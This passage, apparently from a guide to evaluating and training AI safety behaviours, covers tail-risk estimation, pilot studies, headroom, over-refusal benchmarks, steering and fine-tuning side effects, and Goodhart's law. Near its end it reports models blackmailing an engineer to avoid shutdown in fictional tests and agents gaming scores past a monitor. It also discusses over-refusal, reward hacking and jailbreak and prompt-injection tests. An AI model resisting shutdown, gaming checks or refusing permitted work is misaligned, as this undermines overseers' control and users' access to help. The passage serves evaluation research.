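For example, if one request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed it. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts. Qiu warns against this kind of split because it can make predictions look better than they are. Real users will also ask about things the test set doesn't cover.

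The method also assumes that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original could, and that it does so often enough for some to appear in the sample. If it misbehaves in different ways from the original, the estimate may be too low. The team also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason before answering, so they do not show that the method works for agents. A set of 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million.

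In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a behaviour using only a model's answers. Their method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, searches near them for more extreme ones, and repeats this until it reaches the target behaviour. Multiplying the shares of prompts that pass each stage gives the overall probability. If 10% pass the first stage, 10% of the next group pass the second and 30% of the last group reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. They tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts, and caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in use.

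### Running a pilot study

A pilot is a small first study that supplies the numbers for these formulas. Before running it, the team should decide on the smallest change that would matter in practice. It should not take this figure from the pilot, because a small study gives a poor estimate of how much training will help. The team can then proceed as follows.

1. Look for earlier results on the same test. On a coding benchmark, Qiu could predict the precision of a typical new evaluation from the public results of only three earlier systems, with a median error of 1%.
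2. If there are none, run about 30 scenarios five times each on the current model and on one other version, 300 trials in all. The scenarios should come from at least 15 unrelated sources. In Qiu's maths test, most predictions from 15 or more sources were within about 16% of the true value, whereas those from six could be 38% too low.
3. Have several judges score the same sample of transcripts, and have people label some of them.
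4. Estimate the failure rates, the intraclass correlation, the variation in the gap between the models, the disagreement between judges and the cost of a trial.
5. Calculate the size of the full test, then repeat the calculation with less favourable values. In the unpaired example, an intraclass correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would raise the number of trials from 870 to about 1,100.

A sample-size calculation applies only if the full study has the structure that the calculation assumed. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a pilot indicated that one comparison required 55 pairs of results per model. The researchers ran 36 tasks twice, which gave 72 pairs. But they later treated each task as one unit, as the design effect suggests they should, so the original power calculation no longer applied.

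A pilot can also show that more trials would not help much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design considered would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

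A pilot isn't always worth running. Qiu's pilot used 2,560 model calls to plan an evaluation that needed 1,600. A pilot makes more sense when a team will reuse the estimates, for instance to measure the same behaviour after every round of training.

The team can then price the full test. Suppose a trial costs $2, including the judge. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% with 49 shared scenarios and five trials each would cost $980 for the two models. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with separate scenarios would take about 4,700 trials per model and cost nearly $19,000. If the team expects to make 20 such comparisons, testing the second behaviour would cost about $370,000.

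Before rejecting a candidate behaviour because it needs too many trials, the team should check whether shared scenarios, harder scenarios or tail-risk estimation would reduce the number. It should reject the candidate as a training target if detecting the smallest change that matters would still take more trials than the team can run across all its planned comparisons. The same applies if the team can't write enough distinct scenarios, or if judges disagree about the size of the change by more than the change itself and a better rubric doesn't help. A rare behaviour rejected for these reasons may still be dangerous enough to monitor after release.

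## Is there room for the behaviour to improve?

Suppose a model behaves well in 98% of 200 scenarios, failing in only four, and a team wants to know which of two training methods improves it more. If the first method fixes all four failures and the second fixes none, the two trained versions differ on just four scenarios, and McNemar's test uses only those. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight, so the team can't tell a perfect method from a useless one. Researchers call this a ceiling effect.

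A floor effect is the opposite problem. If the scenarios are so hard that the model fails nearly all of them after either kind of training, both methods look useless, even if one would have helped a lot on easier scenarios. In their study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues therefore used only tests on which the model started between 0.05 and 0.9.

### Closed headroom

Chen and colleagues compare training methods by the share of the headroom that each one closes:

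closed headroom = (new score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the safe score before training, and the optimum is the best attainable score, which is set at 1. A result of 1 means the model reached the optimum, 0 means nothing changed, and a negative result means the model got worse.

A gain of 0.05 closes 50% of the headroom when the score starts at 0.90 (0.05 ÷ 0.10), but only about 8% when it starts at 0.40 (0.05 ÷ 0.60). Dividing by the headroom magnifies chance errors in the same way. The table shows the standard error of a score from 200 independent trials, in points and as a share of the headroom.

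| Baseline | Headroom closed by a five-point gain | Standard error of the score | Standard error as a share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8% | 3.5 points | 6% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3.2 points | 11% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 2.1 points | 21% |
| 0.98 | not possible | 1.0 point | 49% |

With a baseline of 0.98, an unchanged model could easily appear to have closed half its headroom, or to have got worse by the same amount. The uncertainty is even larger because the baseline is also an estimate.

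When the optimum is 1, closed headroom is the proportion by which the failure rate fell, so 50% means half as many failures. This makes it useful for comparing methods across tests of different difficulty, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a team has prevented. In 20,000 relevant conversations a day, a five-point gain prevents 1,000 failures daily whether the model started at 0.40 or 0.90.

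### Unwilling, unable or confused

A low score for safe behaviour suggests plenty of room for improvement, but training against a bad propensity can achieve only part of that improvement. The model may score low because it can behave well but doesn't, because it lacks a skill the task requires, or because it misunderstands the test, as OpenAI's models seem to have done when they mistook genuine warnings for planted instructions.

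A team can check whether an agent lacks a skill by testing that skill without the temptation to misbehave. If the agent can identify the safe button when asked which one it is, but presses the other during a task, the problem is probably its propensity. If it can't find the button either way, it needs better vision or more practice with the software. The easiest way to find misunderstandings is to read the answers. Chen and colleagues read about 25 responses to each candidate test to confirm that the model was showing the target behaviour and had not misread the set-up.

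*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction when scoring agents that operate smartphones. The researchers collected 700 risky moments from real phone sessions in more than 130 apps. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscription button. Tapping somewhere irrelevant is neither, so the researchers recorded it separately as a failure to act.

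They gave eight agents the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and scored each agent's next action. The main analysis uses the 684 cases that a program could score. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Failure to act | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
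| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

A test that recorded only whether the agent did harm would score AutoGLM at 90.5%, second best of the eight and slightly ahead of Gemini, but counting safe actions puts it fifth. Its low rate of harm may also be temporary. If AutoGLM learned to act in every case and still chose between safe and unsafe actions as it does now, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to about 33%.

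Two results suggest that failure to act mostly reflects a lack of ability. First, agents that did better on ordinary phone tasks were much more likely to take some relevant action (a correlation of 0.91), but only slightly more likely to choose the safe one when they did (0.24). These correlations come from only eight agents. Second, when Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases, failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. A measure of harm alone would have counted the agents as safer without the screenshots.

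However, agents also fail to act for reasons other than ability. A prompt that let agents proceed without asking when the user had already given permission raised Gemini's rate from 30.0% to 46.5%. Some recorded failures were also sensible alternatives, such as asking the user what to do, though counting all the identifiable ones as safe didn't change any agent's rank.

The separate scores also changed what the developers of these agents should work on. When they should have refused a harmful instruction, three of the weaker agents carried on in 67–70% of cases, which calls for safety training. In the other kinds of case, such as deceptive pop-ups and unnecessary permission requests, 66–83% of failures were failures to act, which training an agent to be more careful would do little to fix. The cases all come from Chinese Android apps and test one decision at a time, so the proportions may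 differ elsewhere.

### When the best level is neither zero nor one

The headroom formula requires an optimum, and for many behaviours the optimum isn't at either end of the scale. In the study of social sycophancy described earlier, models accepted the user's framing of a problem in 90% of answers and human advisers did so in 60%. If training lowers a model's rate to 75%, it closes 17% of the headroom when the ideal rate is taken to be zero, but 50% when the ideal is taken to be the human rate. With the human rate as the ideal, further training that lowered the rate to 40% would bring the headroom closed to 167%, although the model would have overshot and become too argumentative.

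Over-refusal is the best-known case of overshooting. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models with higher safety scores tended to refuse more harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.84), as in the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family had safety scores of 98–99% but answered only 78–84% of harmless requests. A team that looked only at the safety scores would conclude that these models had almost no room to improve.

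Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured J on prompts about biological research and found that Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but had a J close to zero, so it hardly distinguished dangerous requests from safe ones. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 despite refusing about half as often.

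Models don't have to trade unsafe actions for unnecessary refusals. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long tasks with tools, where permission for an action could change along the way, and scored the two errors separately. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 2% for unsafe actions and 7% for unnecessary refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 had 4% and 17%, and Mistral Large 3 had 58% and 33%. Across all 13 models, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.87, so models with more of one error usually had more of the other. These preliminary results suggest that on long tasks, models differ mainly in how well they keep track of what is allowed. On short prompts, as in *SSP-Bench*, they may differ mainly in how cautious they are.

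Training can also give a model better options than a full answer or a refusal. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained models based on whether the answer was safe instead of whether the request was allowed. When asked about a dangerous subject, the model can then give general information and leave out the details that would help an attacker. OpenAI reported that this made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than a predecessor trained to refuse.

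### The ideal interval

Splitting requests into harmful and harmless ones gives two scores, each with an optimum of 1. This doesn't work for every propensity, because the right amount of caution, for instance, can vary by degrees from one task to the next. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deal with this by giving each scenario its own ideal interval, from b₁ to b₂, within which a model's propensity θ leads to success. The full version of the equation introduced at the start is

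P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) · σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) ÷ σ(a′r)²,

where r = (b₂ − b₁) ÷ 2 and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

Here r is half the width of the interval. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability of success exactly 1 at the middle of the interval, however narrow it is. The adjusted slope a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, so the probability is still about one half at each limit. For an interval from −2 to 4 with a = 1, a model at 1 always succeeds, a model at 4 succeeds about 52% of the time, and a model at 6 about 6% of the time.

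Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain the need for these adjustments with the example of a model that prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The interval of bias that still allows the right choice is wider in the second case, but an unbiased model should choose correctly every time in both.

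The researchers tested the equation on twelve models and four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They prompted each model to show a propensity at one of seven levels from −3 to +3, then estimated θ from its answers to about 250 multiple-choice questions. The questions were easy, so that lack of ability would seldom affect the result. The estimated and instructed levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Results were weakest for introversion, where only four models reached 0.9.

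The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable, adding information about propensities to a predictor that used capabilities usually raised AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when they tested the predictor on a benchmark left out of its training data. The gain was close to zero, and not statistically significant, when the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks.

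These gains are small. The experiments also changed propensities through prompts, so they don't show that the equation describes the effects of training. The equation helps a team choose a target mainly by requiring them to specify how much of a behaviour each scenario calls for. For example, a test of overconfident answers should include questions the model ought to answer as well as ones it ought to decline, because otherwise a model that always declines would get a perfect score.

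### How tests run out of headroom

A test is saturated when it can no longer separate current models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests. Four of its tests could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, models passed 92–94% of items on average. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still had much room for improvement. An average of the four would be just under 87%, which would not show that about 60% of the remaining room is in HarmBench.

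Some of the room for improvement on HarmBench may not concern refusal of dangerous requests. A quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues argue that a model's response to these depends mostly on what it memorised. In their analysis, performance on copyright items correlated at only 0.45 with performance on direct harmful requests, compared with 0.79 between direct requests and requests embedded in a longer scenario.

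Saturation depends on which models a team is testing, so a developer of small open models may still learn something from the three saturated tests. For leading models, tests can saturate quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. On the first, the safe score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 1.000 for GPT-5.5. The second used stronger attacks and still had room for improvement, with scores of 0.423 for GPT-5.1 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had retired both tests because recent models had saturated them.

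A score can also stop rising well below the maximum. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations scored out of 100, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.0 after an adjustment for length. On a newer version for clinicians, they scored 46.2 and 60.5. OpenAI believes the older test is close to a noise ceiling, the point at which errors in the test hide any further improvement. A team that assumed models could reach 100 would expect room for another 43 points on the older test, though there may be almost none.

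### Restoring headroom with harder scenarios

OpenAI replaced the retired tests with attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trains to find prompt injections. On attacks hidden in outside material, robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That is 94% of the possible improvement, so even this harder test may soon need a replacement.

Another method is to count a success only if the model withstands every one of several attacks, as OpenAI does in its multi-turn jailbreak tests. Suppose one model resists 99% of attempts and another 99.9%, a difference of less than one percentage point. Over 50 independent attempts, the first resists all of them 61% of the time and the second 95%. But the judge's mistakes also accumulate, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would make a perfect model fail 39% of these 50-attempt trials.

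Teams can also collect real conversations in which existing models failed, as OpenAI does and as Anthropic did for its sycophancy stress test, though this method has the drawbacks already described for that test. They can also use longer tasks. In *BLINDSPOT*, tasks lasted 14.7 turns on average, and some agents took an unsafe action only after several safe steps. A single-turn test would have missed those actions.

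Harder scenarios are useful only if they still test the behaviour the team chose. For example, if a prompt injection is so convincing that a careful person would follow it, the test may measure how well the model detects forgeries more than whether it obeys instructions it should ignore.

### Behaviours close to zero

An unwanted behaviour with almost no room for improvement is a poor training target, but it can become more common again. OpenAI replayed real conversations before release and predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of replies without such content would fall from 0.9995 to 0.9993, a change most tests could not detect, but this would mean 200 more violations per million replies. The evidence for the change is modest, since OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many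 categories. OpenAI judged the rate low enough to release the model and continues to monitor these categories after launch.

How closely a team should monitor a low rate of harmful behaviour depends on why the rate is low. If training taught the model to avoid the behaviour, the team mainly needs to repeat old tests after each update, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks it has already found. If the model lacks the ability, as with many of the phone agents' harmless failures, the team should expect the rate to change as the model improves, and test again whenever it gains a relevant skill.

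## Can training change the behaviour without causing other damage?

A team may not know how to change a behaviour, even when the model has plenty of room to improve. Training may also improve the behaviour but damage something else, such as the model's willingness to answer harmless questions. A team can learn a good deal about both risks from cheaper methods before paying for a full training run.

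| Method | What the team does | What success shows | What may explain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | Tells the model how to behave | The model can already behave as wanted | Vague wording, or a stronger pressure elsewhere in the prompt |
| Steering | Alters the model's internal activity as it writes | A change inside the model can change the behaviour | The wrong pattern, place or strength |
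| Fine-tuning on a small dataset | Trains the model on hundreds or a few thousand examples | A little training changes the behaviour in new scenarios | Poor examples or settings |
| Full training | Adds the target to the developer's normal training | The change is possible alongside everything else the model learns | Too little weight on the target, or rewards that pull the other way |

If one method fails, another may still work. The team should conclude only that this method, with this data and these settings, did not change the behaviour in this model.

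### Instructions and examples

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested an instruction not to lie. For each of 1,500 cases, they asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms to find its consistent answer. They then gave it a reason to misstate the same fact, for instance in a press statement. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model can also raise it by evading the question.

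Ren and colleagues found that a sentence asking for honest and truthful answers raised the score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. Training the models to make their internal activity more like the activity that honesty prompts produce raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. The training helped more than the instruction only on the larger model, and neither method eliminated lying. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may respond differently.

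Putting examples in the prompt takes little more effort than writing an instruction, but a team that tries only this may badly underestimate how far a behaviour can change. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent, developed in a research programme run by Anthropic, that corrects safety failures with little human help. When the agent put 20 examples into the prompt of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the model was still sycophantic in 35% of held-out scenarios. After fine-tuning, the rate was 5.3%.

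### Steering and its side effects

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a pattern in its internal activity. Researchers usually find the pattern by comparing that activity on examples with and without the behaviour. Angell and colleagues used steering to make unsafe versions of models, from which they estimated tail risk. Steering takes much less compute than a full training run, but only teams with access to the model's internal activity can use it.

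Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on three small open models. Two of the methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 50% on a test of unsupported factual claims, but steering largely failed to improve Gemma-2-2B or Qwen-2.5-7B on the same test. They also measured what else changed, using the formula

unintended change = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n),

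where each d is the change in score on one of n tests outside the target. Suppose that one of ten such tests falls by 30 points and the other nine stay the same. The result is √(900 ÷ 10), or about 9.5 points. It would also be 9.5 if all ten tests had improved by 9.5 points, because squaring removes the sign. A team that uses this measure should therefore report the separate changes too.

Unintended changes were largest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, and for moral and political judgements. Changes on reasoning tests stayed below 2%, so a team that checked only reasoning would have missed most of the damage. In one case, Siu and colleagues used a method meant to limit side effects to steer Llama away from contradicting the text it was given, but the model became more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

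Damage can be hard to find even in a closely related behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four small models to refuse fewer harmless requests, then checked their general ability and whether they still refused plainly harmful requests, both on their own and inside a jailbreak. The table shows the share of acceptable responses before and after steering with partial orthogonalisation, a method designed to reduce over-refusal without weakening proper refusals.

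| Model | Harmless requests that look harmful | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

This method hardly changed general ability, and its results in the first two columns are good, but all four models became easier to attack. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen's internal activity. A jailbreak made the activity for a harmful request more like that for a harmless one, so steering the model to comply with harmless requests also made it comply with disguised harmful ones.

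### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

A3 starts from one example of a failure and proposes categories of request that might cause similar failures. It writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each category, then uses the results to choose further categories. Ten rounds produce about 1,100 requests of each kind. A3 holds back some categories for testing and fine-tunes the model on the rest, mixed with ordinary training data. For sycophancy, the harmless cases are conversations in which the user rightly corrects the model, so a model that never accepts a correction will fail them.

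The fine-tuned Qwen model wrongly resisted the user in only 1.1% of the held-out harmless cases. On a sycophancy test by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. This shows that the improvement extends beyond A3's own scenarios, but 42% is still far above the model's 5.3% on A3's test. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on an older sycophancy dataset, which made it more sycophantic. If they had used only that dataset, they might have concluded that fine-tuning could not help.

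The damage also depends on the training settings. Training Llama-3.1-8B with fixed settings tuned for Qwen reduced its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided a drop this large by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary data, but it reduced Llama's sycophancy by only a little over two points.

Consistency training needs no human-written answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a multiple-choice question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user suggested a wrong one. In a variant, they instead trained it to keep its internal activity the same. They compared these methods with preference training, which also teaches the model to avoid the answer it gave under the user's influence, and with training on answers from GPT-3.5, an older model. The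 table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | Consistency training on answers | Preference training | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Preference training worked best on the smallest model but worst on Gemini, where it increased sycophancy. Consistency training closed 23% of the gap between Gemini's original score and a perfect score, which may not be attainable. Irpan and colleagues reported the best of several runs for each method, so this small gain may be partly luck. Training Gemini on an older model's answers lowered its accuracy on general knowledge from 90.3% to 66.4%, while consistency training lowered it by about one point.

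The same kind of training had a much larger effect on jailbreaks, but it also did much more damage. The success rate of attacks on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, while the share of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The training included no examples of answering such requests, and the researchers expect that adding some would help.

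### When training entrenches the failure

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, so it depends on the model behaving well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model doesn't. They first made open models sycophantic by training them on maths problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

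Consistency training on internal activity raised the models' sycophancy by 18.8 points. Consistency training on answers raised it by 10.0 points, though this increase could be due to chance. In models that Africa and Mani had taught to reward hack, the same two methods cut reward hacking by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively. They suggest that sycophancy persists because it usually involves the same validation and praise, whereas reward hacks vary from task to task. They found some support for this in the training answers but do not claim that the explanation is complete.

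These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with models that mostly answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When Africa and Mani compared versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training made the base models 19.8 points more sycophantic on average but barely affected the instruction-tuned ones. A team should therefore first measure the failure rate without the cue and leave out examples on which the model already fails.

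Consistency training also made models help more with harmful requests, a behaviour it did not target. The average score for this behaviour rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Training at full scale

OpenAI tested whether a broad target could work within its normal reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A control model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

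The trained model scored 0.607 on held-out tests of the traits, compared with 0.406 for the control. It also did better than the control on 44 of 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit to users, and the improvement was statistically significant on 30. It did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 points, but only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that used real usage data.

Two further experiments help explain the gains. In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved scores on seven. The effect therefore came from what they rewarded, not just from the new conversations. In the second, they rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19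 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The trained model did no worse on the tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, but it refused more often. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which would mean 12,000 more refusals in a million conversations. The extra refusals do not account for all of the improvement, because the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

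### Designing the test

Many of these results would have been misleading without the right comparison. Five precautions make a test of changeability much more trustworthy.

Any extra training can change a behaviour, so the original model is not always an adequate control. In Africa and Mani's study, training models on their own answers, with no selection for consistency, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. With only the original models for comparison, that reduction would have looked like an effect of selecting for consistency. The control should therefore receive the same amount of training, without the part that targets the behaviour.

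**Repeating the training shows whether a result holds across random seeds.** Two runs with the same data but different seeds can give different models. When Africa and Mani trained sycophantic models to give consistent answers, sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs across several models and seeds but rose by 10 points on average, so a single run could easily have been misleading. Testing one trained model on more scenarios measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how the next run will turn out. Five seeds for each version is a reasonable start if the budget allows.

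A team can increase the amount of training in steps, perhaps using 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, and run the side-effect tests at each step. If the safe score levels off while refusals keep rising, the team should use the smaller amount. If the score doesn't change at any step, more of the same data is unlikely to help. In the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues found that some milder settings improved safety less but also reduced helpfulness less.

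**The trained model should be evaluated on held-out tests.** The test scenarios should differ in kind from those used in training, as A3's reserved categories do, and at least one test should come from other researchers. A score can rise without a matching change in the behaviour, so a good result on familiar scenarios is weak evidence that the behaviour has changed.

**Train the model further on something unrelated.** A later stage of training can undo an earlier gain. Siu and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less safe. The team should give the treated model and the control the same further training, then calculate

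share retained = difference after further training ÷ difference before it.

If the treated model's safe score was 20 points higher than the control's before the extra training and is 15 points higher afterwards, the model has kept 75% of the gain.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried a harsher version by training models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 for a model that had already gone through the beneficial-trait training and by 0.36 for a model from before that stage. On a health test, their scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. The researchers acknowledge that the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had also not received the usual reinforcement learning.

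A separate test with harmful prompts did include the matched control. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the control's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Helpful instructions raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not become less responsive to prompts in general.

### Setting limits on side effects

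A team should decide how much damage it will accept before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to excuse a bad side effect in a model that has done well on the target.

How a team combines its scores can also hide the damage. Irpan and colleagues chose between training runs by a single average of safety and helpfulness, so a large gain in one could make up for a large loss in the other. They say this rule partly explains the drop in Gemini's helpfulness. A3 instead required a failure rate below 5% and a drop of no more than 1% on tests of general ability. Among the settings that met both requirements, the agent looked for the one with the fewest errors on harmless requests.

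The limits should cover at least the three levels that Goyal and Daumé checked: general ability, the nearest related behaviour, and that related behaviour under attack. They should also cover the opposite error, which for sycophancy is contradicting users who are right.

To set a limit, a team can compare the harm it expects to prevent with the harm it might add. In the earlier example of a million conversations a day, 20,000 of them relevant, training that lowered the failure rate from 30% to 20% would prevent 2,000 failures. If the team considers one failure as bad as ten unnecessary refusals, 20,000 extra refusals would cancel the benefit. That many refusals would raise the unnecessary refusal rate in the other 980,000 conversations by about two percentage points. The limit should be well below this, perhaps one point, or the training would achieve almost nothing overall. The 1.2-point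 rise that OpenAI measured would exceed a one-point limit.

A limit is useful only if the tests can detect a breach. A fall that is "not statistically significant" may still be larger than the limit if the test is small. The team should instead require that the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss lies below the limit, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. If both versions of the model answer the same questions, the number needed is about

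questions = (1.645 + 0.84)² × D ÷ L²,

where L is the limit and D is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. This gives an 80% chance of passing if the training did no damage, and at most a 5% chance if the true loss is as large as the limit. With D at 10%, a limit of one point needs about 6,200 questions, but a limit of three points needs only about 690. In the A3 experiments, Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro fell by half a point, but each score had a reported uncertainty of 2.5 points. The result is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the loss stayed within 1%.

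Each extra limit makes it more likely that harmless training will fail by chance. With five independent tests of this size, harmless training would pass all five only about a third of the time. Raising that to about 80% would require nearly twice as many questions per test. It therefore makes sense to set firm limits on a few important side effects and to treat a lower score on any other test as a reason to investigate.

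If training causes more damage than a set limit allows, the team can train less, mix in more ordinary data or try another method. If every method that improves the target behaviour exceeds a limit, the behaviour may still be worth tracking, but it is a poor choice for training until a better method appears.

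## Does the measure still work after a model has been trained on it?

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation. The model's average failure rate on three such tests fell from 22% to as little as 1%, but the training did not reduce misbehaviour on a held-out audit of other situations. A low failure rate on the tests was therefore no longer good evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

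This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

### Four ways a measure can stop working

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. A team that keeps the version of a model with the best sycophancy score selects partly for less sycophancy and partly for luck in the trials, so that version is usually more sycophantic than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

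Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a model into a range where the measure no longer tracks the quality it was chosen to measure. Among ordinary models, those that disagree with users more often may well be less sycophantic. But a judge that counted disagreements would give its best score to a model that contradicted every user.

In causal Goodhart, the team changes the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything. The training on blackmail-like scenarios seems to be a partial case, since it changed the test results far more than the wider behaviour they were supposed to indicate.

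Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be a serious example. Chen and colleagues found a milder example among the AI agents they used to invent and test training methods. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and one such attempt reached the top three.

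### What happens as optimisation increases

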